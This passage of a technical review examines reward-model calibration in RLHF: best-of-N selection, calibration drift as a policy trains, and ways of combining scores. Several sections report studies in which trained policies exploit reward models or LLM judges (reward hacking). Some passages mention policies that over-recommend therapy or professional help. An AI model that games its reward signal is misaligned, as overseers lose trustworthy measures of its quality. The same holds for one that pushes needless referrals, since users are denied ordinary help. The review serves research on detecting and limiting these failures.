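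One reason for the difference may be that a large variance doesn't always mean a long upper tail. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the incorrect responses' scores were skewed towards low values for all six reward models. Obvious nonsense probably increases the variance without ever getting the highest score. In other cases, the crossover may require more than 8,192 responses.

Yano and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their model shows how it can fail at the top. On GSM8K, the scores from the same Skywork model averaged 6.4 for one language model's correct responses and 2.5 for its incorrect ones, with variances of 2.2 and 7.5. Suppose that both distributions were normal and that half of the responses were correct. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct:

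| Score | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 12% | 64% | 89% | 65% | 38% |

Responses are more likely to be right as their scores rise to about 8, then less likely as scores rise further, so no increasing function such as the sigmoid could turn these scores into correct probabilities. Only about one response in a thousand scores above 11, and half of those are wrong. These responses would barely affect an ordinary calibration test, but the crossover given by the formula for $N^*$ is only about 120 responses.

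If a higher score never meant a lower chance of being correct on the same prompt, drawing more responses could not reduce accuracy. A fall in accuracy as N grows is therefore a warning sign. A rise does not show that the scores are calibrated, because they can rank responses well and still be far too high.

### What would a calibration test have to measure?

A test can justify strong selection only if it compares scores with human judgements on the responses that selection produces. For best-of-100, that means drawing 100 responses to each test prompt, keeping the highest-scoring one and asking people to judge it. If the true approval rate is around 90%, about 140 judged winners are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. A random sample would need about 14,000 judged responses to include 140 from the top 1%. Judging only the winners therefore saves human time, although the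 policy still has to generate 14,000 responses.

Testing at one N doesn't justify using a larger N. In the first example above, a developer who tested best-of-10 would find an average gap of 0.03, but the gap would be 0.30 if they then moved to best-of-1,000.

The average over all winners isn't enough either, because errors from scores that are too high on one kind of prompt can cancel errors from scores that are too low on another. Landesberg and Narayan accept that a correct average can hide errors in subgroups and at extreme scores, and suggest checking each tenth of the scores separately. Even that check is too coarse for best-of-100 if it uses unselected responses. If the top 1% of scores are too high by 0.3 and the rest are right, the average error in the top tenth is only 0.03. The test also needs enough winners from each kind of prompt to compare approval rates at the same score,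 and the mix of prompts has to match real use.

Testing calibration for a trained policy requires human judgments of that policy's own responses. A test on the base policy's best-of-N winners covers the high scores the base policy can already reach, but not the responses the policy may learn to produce during training.

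## What happens to calibration when a policy is trained on the score?

Reinforcement learning usually raises the average score. Checking whether human approval rises too requires fresh judgements of the new responses, which few researchers have collected. The early studies compared scores with human preferences after different amounts of training. In a study published in November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration itself during training.

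### The first comparisons with people

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had trained their reward model on a fairly narrow range of summaries, so they tested how hard a policy could optimise it before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an early version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then judged each policy's summaries against the human-written ones, and the researchers compared the results with the win rates that the reward model predicted.

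Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the real win rate fell below the predicted one, and eventually labellers liked the summaries less as the predicted win rate rose. At that stage, recalibrating the scores without changing their order could not have fixed the predictions.

The most heavily trained policy in this experiment had a KL divergence of 250 from the base policy. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as common, so its divergence is at most $\log N$, and reaching 250 would take at least $e^{250}$ draws, a number with 109 digits. The collapse shows what reinforcement learning can do under a weak penalty, but it is little evidence about best-of-100. The reward models agreed with labellers more often on the policies that the researchers recommended. When both summaries in a pair came from such a policy, the agreement rate was 62%. ROUGE, an older automatic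 measure based on shared words, dropped from about 57% agreement on the base policy's summaries to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic tested the reward models that had been well calibrated on crowdworkers' familiar comparisons. They split the comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against a model from one half and scored the policies' responses with models from the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the models not used in training gave lower scores. The policies had apparently learned to exploit errors peculiar to the reward model they were trained on. Larger reward models were more robust across the seven sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. This test needs no new human labels, but it misses any error that both halves of the data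 produce.

The same researchers also had crowdworkers chat with two snapshots of a policy at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which one point of reward score should correspond to about 174 rating points. The policies improved during training, but their scores predicted much higher ratings than the crowdworkers' choices produced, even though the reward model was well calibrated on held-out comparisons.

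The policy's exploitation of the reward model explained only part of the discrepancy. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the human test it took part in the whole conversation. When the researchers scored the actual test conversations, a large part of the discrepancy disappeared. Adding up score differences may also have exaggerated the gains. If snapshot A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. That can be too high even if people prefer A to B and B to C 88% of the time, as the model predicts.

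Some policies from early in the project recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their developers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness. A trained policy's harmlessness scores lay at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range.

### Changing the responses without training

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured calibration directly in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, but on machine-translated text instead of a trained policy's responses. They took a public reward model and the summary comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

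| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries made calibration clearly worse, but translating the prompts did not harm it. With translated summaries, the model's accuracy fell by nearly seven points. If all the error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 87% on the original pairs to 86% on the translated summaries.

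LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the change. Moderate damage to the summaries made calibration worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. This improvement is of limited value, because a model that is unsure about every pair can also be well calibrated.

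The contrast between prompts and responses is probably the result that applies best to a trained policy, because training changes the responses and leaves the prompts alone. The size of the errors may not carry over. A translator doesn't look for wording that the reward model scores highly, and random word changes usually make a text worse. Training searches for high scores, so its responses can move into regions where the reward model is both wrong and confident. There is no reason to expect confidence to fall in time, as it did for nonsense. LeVine and colleagues don't regard word-swapping as representative of any real-world shift, and they doubt that the original preferences still hold for badly damaged summaries.

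### Following a run from checkpoint to checkpoint

More recent experiments have repeated the early finding at several points within one training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports human comparisons of checkpoints from runs with three training methods. The reward rose steadily in all three. Under PPO, the standard method, people preferred the policy after 79 steps to the initial one, but by step 158 its quality had dropped severely, which the reward didn't show. The other two methods, both designed to prevent over-optimisation, avoided this decline, so a rising reward doesn't always lead to a drop in quality.

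*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar divergence between two AI judges. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating from the judge it was trained on rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. If both ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the training judge's ratings imply that the later policy would win 72% of comparisons with the earlier one, and the reference judge's ratings imply 15%. Because the reference judge is also an AI, the drop in its rating doesn't show that human approval fell.

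The quality of the judge can determine whether such a gap opens. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and an LLM judge decided which criteria the answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three frontier models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and counted a new credit as wrong if all three rejected it.

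| Judge used in training | Field | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. New credits are bound to contain more errors than that, since an inconsistent judge can change its verdict when the answer hasn't improved. The rise during training is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the initial level. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, matched the three models' judgments. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the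 end.

Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers even to those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A score can therefore remain reliable for a rubric's criteria while becoming a poor predictor of whether anyone would approve of the whole answer.

Two other studies had people judge a trained policy, with more favourable results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small test in which four LLM judges and a group of non-expert annotators compared a trained policy with its base policy. By majority vote, the LLM judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the base policy in 13.3%. The annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the base policy in 8.7%, with many more ties. If each tie counts as half a win,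 the trained policy won 75% of comparisons according to the LLM judges and 71% according to the annotators. The test covered only the end of the run, so it can't show whether the gap between the LLM judges and the annotators had grown during training.

The other study is the live test of P[Love], the heart-emoji model. Han and colleagues found the close correlation with real hearts in chatbot versions they had not directly optimised for hearts. For the two chatbots they did train on the score, they report only that predicted and real hearts changed in the same direction, which doesn't show that the score still predicted the right number of hearts after training.

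### A judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor did not need human judgements because they trained on mathematics, where an answer key can label every response. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the training set contained 5,584 competition problems. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 solutions per run. The training method, GRPO, makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight solutions to the same problem, and less likely if it is below.

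The runs differed only in the reward. One used the decision model that Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested on benchmarks, and another used the ordinary judge with the same prompt. Both judges gave the probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. A third run rewarded solutions according to the answer key, and a fourth rewarded them by coin toss, because some language models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked every solution in the other runs against the answer key, but those results did not affect training.

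Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated both judges before training began. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders and averaged the results. Then they converted each average probability $p$ into a reward

$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right),$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ to fit 1,024 labelled solutions from four other language models. For the decision model, $a$ was 1.04 and $b$ was −0.56, which turns a raw 0.80 into 0.71. The ordinary judge needed a stronger correction, from 0.80 to 0.55. These numbers stayed fixed throughout training, so the test was whether a correction fitted to other models' solutions would work for a new policy that was itself changing.

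| Reward | Accuracy on held-out problems | ECE during training | Brier score during training | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | | |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | | | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | | |

The decision model's calibration error was about half that of the ordinary judge. Its average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of the growing overestimate that exploitation would produce. The policy's solutions grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. The extra length was probably useful reasoning rather than padding to raise the score, because solutions from the policy trained on the answer key also grew, to 1,049 tokens.

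The held-out accuracies are much weaker evidence about calibration. An error that is the same for all eight solutions to a problem has no effect on GRPO training. This may be why the policy trained with the ordinary judge was only 1.3 points worse, a difference within the experiment's noise, despite that judge's larger calibration error.

This is the best evidence so far that a score can remain roughly calibrated during training, but it comes from an easy case. A judge with 27 billion parameters checked a policy with 1.7 billion for 100 steps, in a single run per reward. None of the rewards was an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. The outcome was whether a mathematical answer was correct, which doesn't depend on the reader's taste, mood or knowledge, so flattery couldn't change it.

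The reported figures could also miss some drift in calibration. The ECE pools all 100 steps, and the gap at each step is averaged over all scores, so the judge could have begun to overrate its highest-scoring solutions without either measure showing it.

### Where it failed

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained a fresh copy of the policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the base policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward now combined the decision model's probability with partial credit for the correct steps before the first error.

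On these problems, the decision model gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its probabilities had been slightly too low and were now too high on average, and its ECE rose to 0.11. It still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the correct answers and about 10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, only about 58% of accepted answers would have been correct.

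A change in the problems seems to explain this failure. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the correction to solutions of mixed difficulty, 36% of which were correct, and then used it where only 17% were correct. The policy doesn't seem to have caused the failure by learning to fool the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the run and the answers didn't get longer.

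The effect of such a change is easy to calculate if correct answers keep the same distribution of scores, and incorrect answers do too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct must then be multiplied by the change in the overall odds, here

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36.$$

A prediction of 0.50 should therefore drop to about 0.27. The same reasoning may explain why the scores were too low in the main run, where the policy presumably got most answers right.

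This result also limits what one can infer from LeVine and colleagues' finding that changing the prompts did no harm. They tested which of two summaries was better, so anything a prompt adds to both scores cancels. A judge that scores single answers has to account for how hard the question is, and selecting problems that a policy usually fails will expose any difficulty it does not account for.

Those hard problems also made up 31% of the training set in the main run. If the judge overrated answers to them by 0.11 there too, it must have underrated answers to the other problems by about 0.12 on average to produce the overall gap of −0.05. These two errors would partly cancel, so the main run's ECE could make calibration look better than it was on either group.

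### Carrying the correction to other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the correction from mathematics to four other subjects, without using any labels from those subjects. This test used 1,024 fixed answers per subject, not answers from a policy in training. The table gives the ECE before and after the correction.

| Subject | Decision model, before | Decision model, after | Ordinary judge, before | Ordinary judge, after |
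|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction improved the decision model's calibration in every new subject and worsened the ordinary judge's in every one. The decision model mainly needed to be less confident overall, and this seems to have been true in all five subjects. The ordinary judge's errors in mathematics evidently differed in kind from its errors elsewhere. Some of the decision model's gains are small, and an ECE of 0.142 for code is still poor. A correction that works for one subject can therefore help in another, but this depends on the judge, and no one can tell whether it will help without labels from the new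 subject.

### Does training always invalidate a calibration?

Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a guide to fast decision models, that the distribution of reward scores shifts as a policy improves, which invalidates any conversion from scores to probabilities fitted on earlier checkpoints. Roitman cites no measurements for this claim, and it is too strong as a general rule. A shift towards higher scores doesn't invalidate the conversion if the chance of approval at each score stays the same for every prompt.

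*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a better argument for expecting drift. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, then even unlimited training data can only give it the best approximation for the responses in that data. As the policy moves away from those responses, a different approximation would be better, and the old one becomes steadily less suitable. The argument doesn't establish how fast this happens, and it wouldn't apply to a reward model that could match human preferences perfectly. A strong judge should therefore drift less than a weak one, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

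The effect on calibration probably depends mainly on how strong the judge is relative to the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak language model but only 17% from a strong one. Better models presumably make more convincing mistakes. These figures compare different models, not checkpoints of one policy, and according to the review, almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the judge was about sixteen times the size of the policy. A policy as capable as its judge might produce wrong answers that get similar scores to right ones, and the Bayes calculation above would then no longer apply.

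If a policy becomes more accurate without exploiting the judge, calibration should change only slightly. Suppose training raises accuracy from 72% to 77%, about as much as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, and the distributions of scores for correct and incorrect answers stay the same. The odds that an answer is correct then rise by a factor of about 1.3 at each score, so a prediction of 0.50 should become about 0.57. Without that correction, the prediction is slightly too low, but exploitation makes predictions too high because it adds bad responses with high scores. A short run in which the policy mostly learns to solve problems can therefore leave calibration almost intact, while a longer run against the same judge ruins it.

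The initial error rate is a poor guide to which of these will happen. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes policies trained with a deliberately faulty checker that accepted numerical answers within a certain distance of the truth. One version accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. The other accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies trained with it did worse, apparently because it pushed them consistently in that direction. Both versions eventually accepted close to 100% of the policies' wrong answers.

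An experiment that could settle the disagreement would fix the conversion from scores to probabilities before training, use judges both weaker and stronger than the policy, and continue training well past the point where independent judges see no further improvement. It would report calibration separately for each checkpoint and for easy and hard prompts, and ask people whether they approve of the responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor may already have part of the answer in their data. They plan to release every response and reward from their runs, and the last ten steps of the main run alone contain 2,560 solutions, enough to check whether the highest scores were still right at the end.

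## Which ways of combining scores break when calibration fails?

Developers often combine scores by adding a response's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, multiplying the scores for the steps of a solution, or averaging scores over thousands of responses. How much a wrong score matters depends on the calculation. The table shows how two errors in one scorer's raw scores affect each result. Products and averages use probabilities, obtained by applying a sigmoid to the raw scores.

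| Use of the scores | Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt | Doubling all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with one score | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO with one score | No effect | No effect |
| KL-regularised training on a raw score | No effect | Changes the policy |
| Adding raw scores from several scorers | No effect on the ranking | Can change the ranking |
| Multiplying probabilities | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |
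| Reporting the average probability as an approval rate | Changes the rate | Changes the rate |

Best-of-N needs only the correct order of the scores for each prompt. Sums of raw scores and KL-regularised training also need correct differences between scores, while products and averages need correct probabilities. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant offset or scale error in the group's scores.

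Averaging scores is the easiest way of combining them to reason about, and it tolerates calibration errors better than multiplying them does. If a developer reports a policy's average score as its approval rate, the reported rate is off by exactly the average error, and errors in opposite directions cancel. On Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard mathematics problems, for example, the decision model's average probability would have overstated accuracy by 11 percentage points.

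### Good on every criterion

Wang and colleagues derived a rule for training a policy to be good in several ways at once. Let $G_i = 1$ mean that a labeller would prefer the response to a reference response on criterion $i$. The trained policy should write what the base policy would write, given that the response is good on all $n$ criteria:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(G_1 = 1, \dots, G_n = 1 \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}.$$

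As with a single criterion, KL-regularised training reaches this target if the utility is the logarithm of the probability. But separate reward models give only the probability of each $G_i$, not the probability that all of them hold. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

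$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

In their example, a balanced response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two criteria, while a lopsided one has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The products are 0.81 and 0.446, so with $\beta = 1$ training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. Adding raw scores is equivalent to multiplying the odds, which gives 81 for both responses, so neither is preferred. The lopsided response's very high score on one criterion makes up for its low score on the other.

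Wang and colleagues compared the sum of log sigmoids with a weighted sum of the raw scores, using two small reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the weighted sum, they tried nine weightings and reported the best. A response won if it scored above the base policy's median on both criteria. The sum of log sigmoids produced wins more often, both in best-of-N with up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning. When the policy had moved far from the base policy, the weighted sum's win rate fell. The researchers attribute this to exploitation of the reward models.

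A larger reward model, rather than people, judged which responses won. It was trained on the same comparisons as the two small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. The best-of-N test also used the base policy's medians as reference scores, so the new rule optimized almost exactly what the test measured. For policies trained on one criterion at a time, Wang and colleagues also asked the language model PaLM 2 to compare responses, and the log sigmoid did better there too. Policies trained with it were also less likely than those trained on raw scores to answer in lists or tell users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

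The rule has no weights. A lower reference score for helpfulness makes that term level off sooner, which shifts training toward harmlessness. An error in a reference score therefore changes the balance between the criteria.

### What one wrong score does

Suppose the reward model for the first criterion overrates the lopsided response by two points. Its probability of 0.45 becomes 0.86, and the product becomes 0.85, slightly more than the balanced response's 0.81. Training with $\beta = 1$ then favours the wrong response, but only by a factor of 1.05. With raw sums, the same error makes that factor $e^2$, about 7.4.

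The log sigmoid limits the damage from overrating a response because a probability can't exceed 1. If a response has a probability $p$ of being good, overrating it can increase its weight by a factor of at most $1/p$. This limit doesn't help best-of-N, which picks the wrong response whether the margin is 1.05 or 7.4.

Underestimates get less protection. This table gives the effect of a two-point error in either direction. With raw scores, every factor would be 7.4.

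| True probability | Estimate if two points too high | Weight multiplied by | Estimate if two points too low | Weight divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.015 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 7.3 |

The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, so errors in a score shrink when the score is well above the reference and stay almost the same size when it is well below. If a reward model wrongly scores a good response far below the reference on one criterion, high scores on the others can hardly compensate. For example, a refusal detector that mistakes a useful medical answer for a refusal could effectively rule that answer out.

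### When judgements are not independent

Even perfect calibration on each criterion doesn't determine the probability that a response is good on all of them. Suppose a response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two criteria. The probability that it is good on both is 0.9 if the failures always occur together, 0.81 if they are independent, and 0.8 if they never occur together. With ten criteria at 0.9, the probability of being good on all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and multiplying the probabilities gives 0.35.

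The assumption concerns the remaining uncertainty about a given response, so it can hold even if helpful responses tend to be more harmful. It fails when the scores depend on the same uncertain fact. For example, if the notice period in a tenant's letter is wrong, the letter is both inaccurate and useless. Raters' general attitudes can also break the assumption, because someone who dislikes a response's tone may mark it down on everything.

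A product of the criteria's probabilities that is too low by the same factor for every response does no harm in training or best-of-N. The ranking gets worse only if the criteria are more closely related for some responses than for others. Using the product as the probability that a response meets every criterion, however, requires accounting correctly for how the criteria are related.

### Adding up a rubric

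When developers train policies on rubrics, the reward is usually a weighted sum of the LLM judge's scores on the criteria. Adding the scores doesn't require the criteria to be independent. If ten calibrated probabilities are all 0.9, such responses satisfy nine of the ten criteria on average.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and still make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. This is the same drawback as in Wang and colleagues' example.

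The weights may also not reflect how much each criterion affects the combined score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the log-odds a judge model gave "yes" over "no". For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average scores of responses that satisfied it and those that didn't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one whose gap is one standard deviation below, even with equal weights.

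Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap can make rankings less accurate, because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of groups of responses that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric, a public dataset.

Calibrated probabilities would have unequal gaps too. Suppose half of all responses satisfy each of two criteria. The judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on the clear criterion and 0.6 or 0.4 on the vague one, and is calibrated on both. The gap between the average score of responses that satisfy a criterion and the average score of those that don't is then 0.64 for the clear criterion and 0.04 for the vague one. Equalising the gaps would multiply the vague criterion's weight relative to the clear one by sixteen, even though the judge does little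 better than chance on the vague criterion.

Fan and colleagues instead clipped extreme scores. For each prompt, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster and used the clusters' medians as the lower and upper limits. The table compares this with three other ways of entering scores into an equally weighted average. The last column shows the score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark graded by a critic model, after GRPO training with the larger judge.

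| Scores in the average | Groups ranked correctly, Mistral-7B judge | Groups ranked correctly, Qwen3.6-27B judge | Writing score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-odds | 75.3% | 84.9% | 45.8 |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 62.8% | Not tested |
| Probabilities | 74.6% | 85.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2% | 85.4% | 52.2 |

The untrained policy scored 43.3. Yes-or-no verdicts did badly partly because they produce many ties, which count as errors. Log-odds and probabilities ranked responses about equally well, but training on probabilities worked better. A ranking test can't detect this difference because it ignores how far apart the rewards are. Clipping also helps because its limits move with the scores, so adding a constant to every criterion's scores for a prompt has no effect, though an error on a single criterion can still matter.

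*From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives a reason to expect only modest gains from better ways of combining scores. With the judge's verdicts on each criterion held fixed, neither different weights nor a hierarchical way of adding them up consistently improved evaluation. The choice of criteria seemed to matter more. This fits the small differences in ranking that Fan and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how much the method of combining scores matters in training.

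### Rules that can veto a response

Some developers let an important criterion cancel the reward, so that high scores on other criteria can't compensate for a low score on that one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A response that scores 0.51 on one essential criterion and 1 on the rest keeps its reward, but if the 0.51 were 0.49, the reward would be zero. A small calibration error near the threshold can therefore distort the reward more than a large one elsewhere.

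Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer veto that follows the logic of the rubric. Credit for citing evidence, for example, should depend on whether the facts are right. If criterion $j$ is a prerequisite for criterion $i$, they replace the judge's probability $p_i$ with

$$q_i = p_i\,\big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain circumstances. With a strong prerequisite at 0.3, evidence scored at 0.9 earns only 0.40. If the judge overrates the prerequisite by two points of log-odds, from 0.3 to 0.76, the credit rises to 0.73.

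Lv and colleagues trained two policies with each method and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard veto | Soft veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard veto did worse than no veto, probably because the judge's mistakes wiped out credit that responses deserved. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the soft veto's response to the weighted sum's in 73% of non-tied cases. The gain doesn't show that the adjusted numbers are true probabilities. Lv and colleagues accept that the judge's scores need not be calibrated, and they chose the values of $\lambda$ by hand.

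An earlier system multiplied probabilities directly. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind that wrote eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is a preference score learned from comparisons, $\bar r$ is its average on a validation set, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the reply follows rule $i$.

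Taking the $n$-th root of the product makes the veto much weaker. Suppose there are twenty rules, and one reply has a probability of 0.99 on each, while another has 0.99 on nineteen and 0.05 on the last. The plain products are 0.82 and 0.04, but the roots are 0.99 and 0.85. If the first reply had a preference factor of 0.5 and the second 0.6, the second would win, although it almost certainly breaks a rule.

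The weight of preference relative to the rules also depends on the arbitrary offset in comparison scores, because $\bar r$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose two replies have preference scores one point apart. If the lower score equals $\bar r$, the better-liked reply gains a factor of 1.46 over the other. If both scores are four points higher, the factor is only 1.01, so the rule scores determine the ranking. If both are four points lower, it is 2.6. Sparrow's developers partly anchored the scores by pushing them below zero when raters said that all the replies were poor.

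In human tests, choosing among eight replies improved Sparrow, and combining this with reinforcement learning gave the best results on both preference and rule-following. The researchers didn't compare the formula with other ways of combining the scores. For reinforcement learning, they instead added the preference and rule scores, after dividing each by its standard deviation because their ranges differed.

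### Multiplying over steps

Best-of-N with a process reward model needs one number for each solution, so developers must combine its step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, then by the chain rule the product is exactly the probability that every step is correct. The steps don't need to be independent.

Small errors compound when step scores are multiplied, however. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give a product of 60%, but if the true probability is 0.90 per step, the whole solution is correct only 35% of the time. Over thirty steps, the product is 21% and the true figure is 4%.

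Calibration can matter even when the product of step scores is used only for ranking. Suppose a careful solution has twenty steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct, and a brief one has five steps, each with a 0.95 probability. The products are 0.82 and 0.77, so the careful solution should rank higher. If the model scores the steps at 0.97 and 0.94 instead, the products are 0.54 and 0.73, and the brief solution ranks higher. The model still ranks the individual steps correctly, and no score is off by more than two percentage points.

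Many process reward models estimate the chance that a solution will end correctly from the current step. Park and colleagues found that two such reward models often overestimated this chance, especially for weaker language models and for hard problems unlike the training data. Multiplying these scores would be wrong even if each one were perfect. If the scores rise from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0 as a solution succeeds, the last score gives the right answer, 1.0, but the product is 0.315 and the minimum is 0.5.

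Researchers often choose how to combine scores by convention. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of process reward models trained as classifiers and takes the minimum for those whose scores can be any real number, in line with earlier work.

The newest comparison, *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), tests how well these rules work when a solution is missing a step. It deletes one step from a solution, rescores the shortened copy and puts it into a pool of 32 in place of another solution. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product rises unless the remaining scores fall enough to compensate. In Zheng's illustration, removing the 0.7 from scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the product by 43%. The geometric mean, which is the product's $n$-th root for $n$ steps, rises by only 5%.

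Zheng tested seven reward models on two mathematics benchmarks. In all 14 combinations, the deletion changed the selected solution more often with the product than with the geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 between the product and the minimum and 12.7 between the product and the last step. For a recent reward model from Qwen, the difference was only one or two points and could have been due to chance.

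This instability doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers. With the Qwen model and unedited solutions, selecting by the product and by the geometric mean each gave correct answers to 447 of 500 school-level problems. On 500 harder problems, the totals were 372 and 369, although the two methods led to different solutions for 216 of them. In most of those 216 cases, both solutions had correct answers.

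Other tests also found small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of all step scores to choose among eight solutions. Average accuracy was 40.7% with the last step and 40.6% with the product for one language model, 24.7% and 23.7% for a second, and 42.1% with either rule for a third.

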